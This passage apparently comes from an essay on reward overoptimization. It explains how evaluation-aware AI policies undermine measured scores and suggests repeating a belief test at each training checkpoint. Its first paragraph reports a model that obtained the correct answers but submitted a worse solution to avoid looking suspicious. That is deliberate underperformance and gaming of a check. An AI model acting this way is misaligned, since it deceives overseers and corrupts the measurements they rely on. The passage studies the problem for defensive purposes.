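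The measurements also become less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues' policies could affect the gold model's scores only through the quality of their answers. A policy that recognizes an evaluation may behave better there than in use, so measured V can stay high after actual V has fallen. U can also be misleading. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model that had gained access to the correct answers submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Watching for a sudden jump in U would not have revealed that exploit.

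These objections apply most clearly to agents that can inspect or interfere with their test environment. Most of the proxies in this section were tests, verifiers or other automatic graders. The 2022 policies wrote short answers for a learned reward model they could not examine, and the old curves may still describe that kind of training fairly well. There is less evidence of strategic behavior towards learned reward models, although the invented graders in the belief test show that a model can act on beliefs about a grader without access to its code.

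Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. Developers who use an overoptimization curve could repeat the belief test at each checkpoint they use to fit the curve. If the gap between the two copies is small and steady, they have some reason to extend the curve. If the gap widens, as it did during o3's training, the measurements from earlier checkpoints come from a policy that responded to its scorer differently.
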